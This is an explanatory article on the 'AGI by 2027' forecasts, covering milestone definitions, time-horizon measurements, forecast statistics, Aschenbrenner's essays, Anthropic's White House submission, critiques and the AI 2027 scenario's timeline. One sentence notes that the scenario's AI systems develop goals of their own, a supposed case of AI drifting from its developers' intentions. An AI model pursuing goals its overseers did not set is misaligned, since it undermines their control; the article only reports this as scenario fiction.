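# AGI by 2027: How Scenario Forecasts and Insider Essays Put One Year into Circulation

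## What does it mean to forecast AGI by 2027?

"AGI by 2027" is shorthand for the view that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people can do, could arrive by the end of 2027. An essay series from June 2024 and a detailed scenario from April 2025, *AI 2027*, made the phrase familiar. Yet Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), who wrote the scenario, mostly expected AGI later than that. In November 2025 they added a note to its foreword explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year when they published, while their medians (the dates by which they put the chance at 50%) were somewhat later. A single forecast can have a most likely year that is earlier than its median.

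Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, reports that OpenAI fired him in April 2024, by his own account because he had sought outside comments on a safety document. He then founded an AGI investment fund, which he launched alongside the essays. The series runs to 165 pages and 50,000 words, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (Axios, 2024). *AI 2027* has five authors. Daniel Kokotajlo, also formerly of OpenAI, leads the AI Futures Project, the research group that published it. Eli Lifland is a forecaster with a strong competitive record, Thomas Larsen came from AI policy and safety research, and Romeo Dean was a computer science student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their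 drafts in a livelier style. Their story follows a fictional company whose AI systems take over coding, and then AI research, during 2027.

### What counts as AGI

In episode *50* of the podcast AXRP (2026), host Daniel Filan asked Lifland what drove the prediction of superhuman AI in 2027. Lifland first asked what Filan meant by "superhuman", since the answer depends on the milestone. His group has mostly stopped using the word "AGI" for precise work. A footnote in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the forecasting model behind the scenario, uses "AGI" only as a loose name for a group of achievements. Each achievement has its own name and test, and they are listed here from easiest to hardest.

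| Milestone | What the AI can do | How the authors pin it down |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding | Working alone on 5% of the company's computing power, it gets as much coding done as the human coders would without AI |
| Superhuman Coder (SC) | The work of the company's best engineer, faster and more cheaply | On 5% of the computing power, the company can run 30 agents per human research engineer, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer |
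| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | All of AI research, including the choice of experiments | It matches the research judgement of a human staff in which everyone is as good as the top researcher |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at least as well as top human experts | Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
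| Superintelligence (ASI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, far better than the best humans | Its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional |

AI Futures Project's headline milestone in April 2025 was the superhuman coder (SC). It later switched to the automated coder (AC), which drops the requirement for thirtyfold speed and numbers. Both milestones concern writing code. The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) adds what the group calls research taste, the skill of picking directions and learning from results. The group has tightened some parts of the SAR definition and loosened others. The 2025 version also required thirtyfold speed and numbers. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) states that when the group uses "AGI" precisely, it means top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI).

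Nobody knows how far apart these milestones are. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assumed that SC arrives in March 2027 and estimated when ASI would follow. Their median was April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to some time after 2100. Two people can therefore agree on when SC will arrive and still disagree by decades about ASI.

Aschenbrenner used a different threshold. In the opening chapter of his series, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he says that by 2027 models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is close to SAR. A few paragraphs later he describes something like drop-in replacements for remote workers, which is closer to TED-AI. The shift is easy to miss, and the difference is considerable unless automated research quickly leads to everything else.

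Definitions can change a forecast more than evidence does. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations, though most people would think these sound like nearly the same event. The blog Planned Obsolescence warns that changing the definition can double or triple the median wait even for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. It splits even "automating AI research" into three stages. At adequacy, research would continue, though poorly, with no humans at all. At parity, losing the AIs would hurt progress more than losing the humans. At supremacy, removing the humans would speed up research. The blog guessed that parity would come a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy up to a year after that.

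### Time horizon

To put a date on any of these milestones, a forecaster needs something measurable to extrapolate. The *AI 2027* authors leaned on the time horizon, a measure that METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's researchers timed skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and set AI systems the same tasks. The next step, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, is to fit an S-shaped curve to each system's results. If *t* is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

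p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t)),

where p is the system's chance of success and the data fix a and b. Success grows rarer as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p equals one half, that is, where log t = a/b. An 80% horizon comes from the same kind of reading at a higher point on the curve, so it is always shorter.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is large. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. When Lifland recorded the AXRP interview, Filan, who then worked at METR, put the latest 50% horizon at about 14 hours. These figures measure how long the task takes a human expert, and the AI may finish it much sooner.

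METR (2026) cautions that its error bars have typically spanned a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models, because the hardest tasks in its collection are no longer hard enough. The horizon also depends on the kind of task. Horizons for mathematics look similar to those for software, but horizons for computer work that depends on seeing the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. A system with a one-day horizon in coding is therefore some way from doing a day of ordinary office work, and a forecaster has to use judgement to get from the METR trend to TED-AI.

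### One forecast, several dates

Even with the milestone settled, "by 2027" can mean before 2027 begins or before it ends. Aschenbrenner clearly meant the latter, since he traced his trends through the end of 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, the supplement that estimated when SC would arrive, wrote of a substantial chance "by and in 2027", which explicitly includes the year itself. Headlines rarely make this clear. The difference matters because a forecast that peaks in 2027 gives that year more probability than any other.

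An example makes this concrete. The numbers are invented for illustration and belong to none of the authors. Suppose that at the start of 2025 a forecaster assigns these chances to the arrival of AGI, under some fixed definition:

| Period | Chance of arrival in this period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3% | 3% |
| 2026 | 12% | 15% |
| 2027 | 25% | 40% |
| 2028 | 16% | 56% |
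| 2029 | 10% | 66% |
| 2030 | 7% | 73% |
| Later or never | 27% | |

The modal year, the one with the highest probability, is 2027. (The last row is bigger, but it covers every year from 2031 onward and the possibility that AGI never comes.) The cumulative probability, or the probability that AGI arrives by a given date, is 15% at the beginning of 2027 and 40% at the end. The median, the date when it reaches 50%, falls in 2028. Getting there takes ten of that year's sixteen percentage points, which puts the median in August if the chance is even across the year.

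Newspapers could accurately report this forecast under three different headlines: "Forecaster names 2027 as likeliest year for AGI", "Forecaster's median for AGI is 2028", and "AGI will probably not arrive by the end of 2027, says forecaster". The third is true because the forecast gives a 60% chance that AGI won't arrive by then. If one paper ran the first headline in spring and the second in autumn, its readers would conclude that the forecaster had pushed the date back a year, although the forecast hadn't changed. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), AI Futures Project complained of coverage that compared its old mode with newer medians.

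A forecaster's median can also move later just because time passes without AGI, even as the forecaster becomes more confident in 2027. If 2025 and 2026 pass with no AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else, the 15% assigned to those years is gone, and the remaining 85% has to be scaled up to 100%. The chance for 2027 rises from 25% to about 29%, and 2027 remains the mode, but the median moves from August 2028 to February 2029.

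Forecasts from computer models introduce another kind of date. A model like the one behind *AI 2027* takes many uncertain inputs, such as how fast the time horizon doubles. Forecasters usually run such a model as a Monte Carlo simulation, in which the program draws a value for each input at random from the range the forecaster thinks plausible, computes an arrival date, and repeats this thousands of times. The results form a distribution with a mode and a median. A quicker method is to set every input to its own median and run the model once, but the resulting date often differs from the median of the distribution.

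In another invented example, AGI requires two steps, one after the other, and each is equally likely to take half a year, one year or four years. The median for each step is one year, so a single run with median inputs gives two years. The nine equally likely combinations add up to 1, 1.5, 1.5, 2, 4.5, 4.5, 5, 5 and 8 years, so the median total is 4.5 years. The single run is two and a half years too early because a slow outcome in either step is enough to delay AGI.

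Sometimes an input has no median, and a single date from the model then depends on which growth curve is chosen. Lifland's version of the 2025 time-horizon model gave a 45% chance that horizons grow exponentially, 45% that they grow faster than that, and 10% that they grow more slowly. AI Futures Project later reported that, with the other inputs at their medians, the model predicts a superhuman coder (SC) in January 2027 on the faster curve and in September 2028 on the exponential one.

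The authors give their own beliefs in a separate all-things-considered forecast, where they adjust a model's result for whatever they think it leaves out. In April 2025, Lifland's all-things-considered forecast for SC was 2030, later than the medians of both his models, mainly because he suspected that the models contained mistakes.

### Long tails and conditions

In the illustrative forecast, the probability climbs steeply to 2027 and then declines over decades. Forecasts of arrival times nearly always have this shape, so the median tends to be later than the mode. One reason is that AGI cannot arrive before today but could take a century. Another is that uncertainty about speed tends to be proportional. In *AI 2027*, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, AI systems go in about a year from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at every task. *AI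 2027* treats a pace up to five times faster or slower as plausible. At those extremes, the faster pace would shorten the year by less than ten months, while the slower one would lengthen it by four years.

Forecasts also depend on the supply of money, chips and people. Lifland told AXRP that AI companies cannot keep expanding their computing power and research staff at the present rate for more than a few years. If AGI has not come by then, each further year brings less progress than the last, so the remaining probability is spread thinly over many years. One of the modellers at the AI Futures Project remarked that, for the same reason, evidence that AGI is further off can make a forecaster less sure of the date.

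The authors' own forecasts have long tails. In December 2025, Lifland gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. Kokotajlo's dates were earlier, but he still gave a 6% chance that there would be no AGI by 2050. An average date is no help with forecasts like these, because any chance that the event never happens makes the average infinite.

Most of the published numbers are also conditional. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no large catastrophe, no serious disruption to supply chains, and no slowdown imposed by governments or adopted by the companies themselves. Their group, the AI Futures Project, acknowledged in its August 2026 update that its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, although some authors had assumed there would be none. It chose to make its forecasts conditional on things going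 "as fast as is technically feasible", which it considered more informative than guessing how much slowdown to expect.

A conditional forecast gives an earlier date than an unconditional one whenever a slowdown is a real possibility. The two are related by

P(by end of 2027) = P(by end of 2027 | no slowdown) × P(no slowdown) + P(by end of 2027 | slowdown) × P(slowdown).

Suppose the 40% in the illustrative forecast assumes that nobody slows AI down. If the chance of a slowdown is 30%, and a slowdown would cut the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 to 10%, then the overall chance is 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.30, or 31%. The assumption also affects how anyone can grade the forecast. If governments halted the largest training runs early in 2027 and no AGI appeared, that outcome would not count for or against the 40%, because the forecast's condition was not met.

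## Why did AI insiders name 2027 in 2024 and early 2025?

Two forecasts from people inside the AI industry, or close to it, pointed to 2027 before *AI 2027* appeared. Aschenbrenner published his in June 2024 and supported it with a long argument and numbers that a reader can check. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sent its forecast to the White House in March 2025, giving a date and a definition but very little argument.

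Aschenbrenner entered Columbia University at fifteen and, according to The New Atlantis, graduated as valedictorian at nineteen. He later worked for the philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, leaving before the exchange collapsed. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people. At OpenAI he had colleagues who already expected AGI soon. He says he warned of security gaps there before the company fired him, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. He notes at the front of his essays that they draw only on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip.

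### Counting orders of magnitude

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) measures progress in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, so a threefold gain is about half an OOM and a hundredfold gain is two. The unit is convenient because you can combine successive gains by adding their OOMs.

He applies it to effective compute, which combines the amount of computation that goes into training a model with the efficiency of the training method. If a new algorithm matches the old performance with a tenth of the computation, he counts that as ten times more compute. With C for physical computation and A for algorithmic efficiency,

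log₁₀(effective compute) = log₁₀ C + log₁₀ A.

He used Epoch AI's public estimates for C. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) took about 4 × 10²¹ operations to train, and GPT-4 (2023) took between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵. He read this as a 3,000- to 10,000-fold increase, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs. Over the previous fifteen years, the computation used to train leading models had grown by about 0.5 OOMs a year. Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for progress in chips, gave only 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade, and most of the difference came from companies spending far more.

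There is less evidence for gains in algorithmic efficiency. In image recognition, where researchers published their methods, efficiency improved by about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year from 2012 to 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars, partly because the leading companies had stopped publishing. Aschenbrenner credited algorithms with 1 to 2 OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

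| Period | Computing power (OOMs) | Algorithms (OOMs) | Effective compute (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 3.5 to 4 | 1 to 2 | 4.5 to 6 |
| Four years after GPT-4, at the trend rates | 2 | 2 | 4 (10,000-fold) |
| Aschenbrenner's range to the end of 2027 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 3 to 6 |
| His best guess | about 3, by subtraction | 2 | about 5 (100,000-fold) |

At the best guess, a company that needed three months to train GPT-4 could repeat the job in 2027 in about a minute.

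At one OOM a year, the trend rates alone give 4 OOMs in four years, which is within his range but short of the 4.5 to 6 that separated GPT-2 from GPT-4. One way to reach 5 is to assume 3 OOMs of extra computing power, which would take a cluster costing $100 billion or more. He called that plausible, but thought 2 OOMs very likely. Another way is to count from an earlier date. He notes in his appendix that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. The five years and four months from then to the end of 2027 are enough for 5.3 OOMs at the trend rates. Someone who accepts every trend in the essay could therefore date the next jump of this size anywhere from 2027 to 2029.

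### Unhobbling

The table omits Aschenbrenner's third source of progress, which he called "unhobbling". He thought that models picked up abilities in training that they had no way to use, and that removing these handicaps would make them more capable. Language models, like people, do badly on hard mathematics problems when they have to answer with the first thing that comes to mind. Letting them write out intermediate steps, a technique called chain of thought, can be worth more than a tenfold increase in effective compute on such problems. Tools and training on human feedback also help. On METR's tasks for AI agents, the raw GPT-4 model succeeded 5% of the time, and the version OpenAI released succeeded 20% of the time. Better training and supporting software raised the figure to nearly 40%.

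He left these gains out of the sum because they have no common unit, though he thought they were at least roughly as large as the others. He expected three more gains by 2027: models would learn a company's documents and habits as a new employee does, operate a computer as a person does, and think for much longer before answering.

He quantified only the gain from longer thinking. GPT-4 could make coherent use of a few hundred tokens (word fragments), which he equated with a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would correspond to months of work and require about 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more computation per answer. Research on the board game Hex had found that 1.2 OOMs of extra computation during play could replace 1 OOM in training. If a similar ratio held for language models, which he acknowledged was a big "if", 4 OOMs of extra thinking would be equivalent to about 3 OOMs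 of extra training, roughly the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

### From a larger model to an automated researcher

Aschenbrenner linked effective compute to AGI by comparing models with schoolchildren. He put GPT-2 at roughly the level of a preschooler and GPT-4 at that of a smart high-school student. Another jump of the same size should produce something like a PhD or a leading expert. Unhobbling would then turn the model from a chatbot into an agent that can work alone for weeks.

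He conceded that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed", but argued for extrapolating anyway because scaling had kept surprising people who expected it to stop. When researchers released MATH, a set of competition problems, in 2021, GPT-3 solved about 5% of them, and professional forecasters predicted slow progress. The best models reached 50% within a year and later passed 90%. This is decent evidence that more effective compute brings better models, but it doesn't establish how many orders of magnitude separate GPT-4 from a competent AI researcher, and the date depends on that number.

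AGI matters so much in the essay because Aschenbrenner expected it to take over AI research first. AI researchers work entirely on computers, where they read papers, think of experiments, run them and interpret the results. He argued that AI could do this job without mastering robotics or laboratory biology, and that it could match or beat the best human researchers by the end of 2027.

Companies could then run many copies. He assumed tens of millions of chips, each producing about 33,000 tokens an hour, for a total of around a trillion tokens an hour. A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute produces 6,000 an hour, so the chips would equal almost 200 million people, or roughly 100 million if half the chips were set aside for experiments. He expected research to speed up by a smaller factor than the workforce grew, because experiments would still compete for computing power, but he thought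 a tenfold speed-up was a conservative estimate. At that rate, the field would make a decade of algorithmic progress, about 5 OOMs, in a year. On this schedule, an intelligence explosion would be under way by 2028 or 2029, with superintelligence by 2030.

### How confident Aschenbrenner was

In the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's main claim is that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". Later in the chapter he makes a much stronger claim, "We are on course for AGI by 2027", and then adds that "the error bars are large". He defines AGI as a system that could fully automate his own job or his friends' jobs, including all the work of an AI researcher or engineer. The chapter gives no numerical probability for the date.

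He considered a shortage of training data the most serious risk. Meta's Llama 3 had trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, while a lightly cleaned copy of much of the public internet held about 30 trillion. Repeating the same text helps only up to a point. He saw a "very real chance" that the shortage would stall progress, though he guessed the companies would find a way around it.

In an addendum to the chapter, he explains why he expected AGI this decade. He had once spread his uncertainty over many years, but came to think he should spread it over orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI needs up to 15 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-4, and that every amount in that range is equally likely. If companies add 5 OOMs by the end of 2027, there is a one-in-three chance of AGI by then. If the range stops at 10 OOMs, the chance is one in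 two. The argument supports a large chance of AGI by 2027, but how large depends on the range, which nobody knows. He expected growth in compute to slow sharply in the 2030s, once spending neared the limit of what the economy could afford, so he thought a forecaster's modal year should be "later this decade or so". He acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree about the median.

At the end of the series, Aschenbrenner calls the story the "single most likely scenario" for the decade but adds that he has almost certainly got important parts wrong. The prediction spread more easily without that caveat. When he discussed the essays at Stanford that September, the abstract in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024) opened with "strikingly plausible" and left the caveat out.

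He also invested based on his forecast. An investor in his fund told Fortune that Aschenbrenner had pitched it on how much AGI would affect the world economy (*As AI bubble warnings mount, a 23-year-old's $1.5 billion hedge fund shows how prophecy turns into profits*, 2025). The fund returned 439% in the first half of 2026, as The Decoder reported, and then lost about 67% in July. It was still up around 80% on the year, according to NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions*. It had bought AI-related shares with borrowed money and had to sell most of its public holdings to the hedge fund Citadel at a discount. By November he was discussing a relaunch, and Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* put the fund's stake in Anthropic at an estimated $5 billion. These swings are poor evidence about AGI, because such a fund can gain or lose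 money whether or not AI advances quickly that year.

### Objections in Lawfare

In August 2024, Trent Kannegieter published a rebuttal, *AI Timelines and National Security*, in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Kannegieter (2024) argued that Aschenbrenner had assumed away several problems whose solutions would need new tools and more time, though he did not argue that AGI was impossible. He also pointed out that Aschenbrenner was raising money on the same thesis.

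Kannegieter first challenged Aschenbrenner's comparison of GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. Teenagers can drive and deal with customers, and they don't invent court cases for a legal brief, as GPT-4-era models did. Aschenbrenner admitted that GPT-4 was uneven and blamed most of the gaps on hobbling. His forecast also requires only that AI be good at AI research at first. Even so, a model far ahead of a teenager in some skills and far behind in others has no single place on a scale of school years, and it is hard to say where the next 5 OOMs would move it.

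Kannegieter also denied that language models could reason. They did poorly at arithmetic with long numbers, and their best score on ARC, a collection of abstract visual puzzles, was 43% against a human average of 84%. Later models have scored far higher, so this part of the critique is out of date. Kannegieter also conflated reasoning with consciousness. A forecast about which jobs AI can do depends on how well the model does the work, whether or not it understands anything.

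Kannegieter's point about data was better. He cited an estimate that high-quality public text would run out around 2028, and added that much expertise is never written down. Aschenbrenner had hoped that models could learn by practice, as the Go program AlphaGo did by playing millions of games against itself. Kannegieter replied that most work, unlike Go, has no clear winner. Whether that objection rules out the 2027 date depends on the kind of work. Code can be tested and many mathematical answers are easy to check, so practice can teach a good part of an AI engineer's job. Feedback on which experiments are worth running is much slower and noisier.

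He also complained that the word "hallucination", for a model's confident fabrications, occurs only once in 165 pages. An automated researcher that builds on its own false results would soon be useless. If each step is 99% reliable and nothing catches the errors, a hundred-step project succeeds only 37% of the time. An agent that runs tests and notices its mistakes does better, which is why so much of the 2027 case depends on error correction. Aschenbrenner thought a small amount of further training might teach models to correct their errors. Kannegieter objected that Aschenbrenner hedged such claims with "could" and "it seems possible".

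Kannegieter offered no date of his own. He observed that even if AGI came ten years later than Aschenbrenner predicted, it would still arrive long before 2060, the year by which surveyed AI researchers saw a 50% chance that work like theirs would be automated. He thought the ten-year delay would matter a great deal to governments, which might take drastic steps to win a three-year race but would have time for safety research in a longer one.

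### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI". The company took the phrase to the government on 6 March 2025, in a submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had asked for advice on a national AI plan. Anthropic (2025) defined powerful AI by four properties:

- It matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering.
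- It can use every interface open to a person doing digital work, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet.
- It can reason through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to.
- It can control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

Anthropic summed this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". This is a higher standard than Aschenbrenner's, because his AGI has to replace a good AI researcher, while Anthropic's has to match a Nobel laureate in most fields.

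Anthropic stated its date with varying confidence. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, the October 2024 essay that the submission cites, Amodei wrote only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. In the submission, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In its public announcement of the submission, Anthropic wrote more firmly that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and attributed this to Amodei's essay, which contains no such sentence.

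Neither document explains how the company arrived at the date. The submission refers to "current research trajectories", and the announcement cites the abilities of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other recent systems. Amodei's essay hints at another basis for the date. He imagined millions of copies of a future model working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and noted that this number matched the computing clusters he expected by about 2027. Anthropic also projected that training a single leading model in 2027 would draw about five gigawatts, and it asked the government to help add 50 gigawatts of power for AI by that year. Aschenbrenner had likewise counted forward to the clusters of 2027. Insiders may have named 2027 partly because the companies' building plans reached only about that far.

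### Greenblatt's test

A forecast this loose is hard to mark right or wrong. In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to set a clearer test in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He took powerful AI to mean AI that can do virtually all of three kinds of work: AI research and development, the remote part of research at most companies in most scientific fields, and most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. He would count the prediction as failed if AI is obviously incapable of all three at the start of July 2027. Anthropic never gave a probability, so he assumed it meant about 50%. He cautioned against drawing too much from a single miss, because predictions made at 50% will often be wrong.

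Greenblatt also wanted evidence before the deadline. *AI 2027* reaches roughly this level of ability in September 2027, and he judged that real progress in October 2025 was about four months behind the scenario. To get there by March 2027, AI would have to make the remaining progress in about 60% of the time the scenario allowed, so he shortened the scenario's timeline to match.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do inside an AI company |
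|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | | Does virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | | Does virtually all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | | Meets the definition of powerful AI |

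Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%, though he thought AGI more likely than not within ten years. He mainly objected that the schedule ran far ahead of the measured trend. Extending METR's time-horizon data to the end of 2026 gave a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours. He guessed that horizons on real work inside AI companies were about half as long, so AI would be handling tasks of roughly a working day when the schedule called for full automation. The trend figure proved conservative, as the horizon Filan quoted to AXRP during 2026 was already about 14 hours.

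Greenblatt gave other reasons that do not depend on that trend. METR compares AI with good engineers, but full automation requires beating the best ones at their hardest tasks. He expected a long tail of awkward skills to hold AI back after it could do almost everything else, which resembles Kannegieter's complaint about uneven abilities. He also estimated that if AI made engineers ten times as productive, overall AI progress might be only 70% faster, because research also needs ideas and computing power. Powerful AI might still be one to four years away after AI had completely taken over engineering.

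Greenblatt took one counterargument fairly seriously. AI had gone from almost incapable of doing software engineering on its own to fairly good at it in the eighteen months to late 2025. Someone who trusted that impression over any benchmark could reasonably expect AI to close the remaining gap in another eighteen months. Greenblatt agreed that the trend data covered too short a period to rule this out, and he widened his uncertainty for that reason. He wrote for Redwood Research that if progress in the first half of 2026 matched the compressed schedule, he would shift aggressively towards earlier dates. Even then, he would give powerful AI perhaps a 15% chance of arriving by early 2027 and even odds by the start of 2031.

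## What did the AI 2027 scenario depict, and what did its authors expect?

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story in which a fictional American company automates coding in March 2027 and reaches superintelligence that December. Kokotajlo and colleagues published it on 3 April 2025, four weeks after Anthropic had given the White House a similar date without explaining how it might come about. None of the median forecasts the authors gave publicly that spring fell in 2027. Kokotajlo's was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031, though Lifland had written most of the first draft.

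### "What 2026 Looks Like"

People listened to Kokotajlo largely because of a blog post he wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. *What 2026 Looks Like* described year by year how he thought AI would develop. He foresaw that models would reason in written steps, that companies would devote more computation to this reasoning, that training runs would cost $100 million, and that the United States would impose sweeping controls on chip exports.

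Alexander listed three errors in Kokotajlo's earlier predictions when he announced the new scenario in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Kokotajlo had expected the export controls in mid-2024 and AI victories over people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came sooner, in late 2022. He had also predicted a rise in AI-written propaganda, which never happened.

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo the year after the post. While he worked there, he could say little in public about the future, and he did not publish his promised sequel covering 2027 and beyond. He resigned in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, which cost him equity worth millions of dollars, according to the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He then founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel.

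Thane, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, asked Kokotajlo, in effect, how much his 2021 forecast should count in favour of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo replied that people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2021 had thought the post seemed about right, so much of his advantage had come from paying attention to AI when few others did. He also considered *AI 2027* more speculative, because the 2021 post extended ordinary trends, while the new scenario does so for about two years before an intelligence explosion begins. His record is therefore good evidence for the chapters on 2025 and 2026, but much weaker evidence for those on 2027.

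### How the team wrote it

Lifland told AXRP that he wrote the first draft in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. Larsen joined in mid-2024, and Dean worked part-time on the forecasts for computing power and security. Alexander joined as a part-time volunteer in October.

They wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again, and repeated this many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on feedback from more than 100 people. (The counts vary: AI Futures Project's *About Us* has "more than a dozen" exercises in one place, over 30 in another, and hundreds of reviewers.)

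Each exercise takes four hours and needs 8 to 14 players, who have included AI company researchers, congressional staffers and journalists. Every game opens in April 2027, when a superhuman coder (SC) has been built and China has a stolen copy. Most games end in superintelligence, and all of them include cyberattacks. China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have escalated to a world war. The authors could learn a good deal from the exercises about what governments and companies might do after SC arrives, but not whether it would arrive by April 2027, because every game assumes that it does.

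The team's numerical forecasts did not produce the date either. Dean's work on computing power came early and went more or less directly into the story. The team later forecast when a superhuman coder (SC) would arrive and how fast progress would be afterwards. Lifland said these later forecasts influenced the spacing of the milestones but otherwise mainly explained the team's reasoning.

AI 2027 includes some unlikely events because a story that always followed the likeliest outcome would be unrealistic. Lifland gave AXRP the example of a drastic event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who chose the likeliest outcome each month would always leave it out, yet the chance that it happens at least once in the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 is 1 − 0.97³³, or about 63%. Any particular unlikely event in the story will still probably not happen. Lifland recalled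 giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the specific goals that the AI systems in the story develop.

### From stumbling agents to superintelligence

AI 2027 opens in mid-2025 with AI agents that can order a burrito or add up a spreadsheet but often bungle the job. Coding agents are more useful and sometimes save their users days of work. By late 2025 a fictional company, OpenBrain, is building the largest data centres in the world and concentrating on AI that can speed up AI research.

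Kokotajlo and colleagues express that speed-up as a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, and more computing power for the rest, so a multiplier of 4 roughly doubles the overall pace.

In early 2026, Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI help. The model knows more facts than any human but fails at simple tasks that take many steps, and it needs careful management, like a scatterbrained employee. In the middle of the year, China begins to pool its AI companies' researchers and chips under one firm, DeepCent, which is about six months behind OpenBrain. By late 2026, the market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, the stock market has risen 30% in a year, and 10,000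 people march against AI in Washington.

In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which it trains almost continuously and has not released. The multiplier is now 3. Chinese spies steal the model in February. Agent-2's research leads in March to Agent-3, which automates coding. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but the multiplier rises only to 4 because experiments still take time and Agent-3 is poor at choosing them. Agent-3 has improved by June, when the multiplier is 10 and most of OpenBrain's human staff can no longer contribute usefully. AI 2027 describes this stage using Amodei's phrase about a country of geniuses in a data centre. In July the company announces that it has achieved AGI and sells a cheaper version of Agent-3 to the public.

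Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. In September, 300,000 copies of it think 50 times as fast as people and make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

The scenario's appendix assigns a month to each milestone, and Kokotajlo and Lifland compare those months with their own forecast, which assumes a superhuman coder (SC) arrives in March 2027. The milestone between the superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence is an AI that is vastly better than the best human, but only at AI research.

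| Milestone | Month in the story | Median forecast | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | August 2027 | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | December 2027 | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 |

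The story follows the medians closely until the last step, which comes four months early. Some of the dates are also inconsistent. The chapter that introduces Agent-4 as the superhuman AI researcher is set in September, a month after the date in the table, and a summary on AI Futures Project's research page describes *AI 2027* as predicting superintelligence in 2028.

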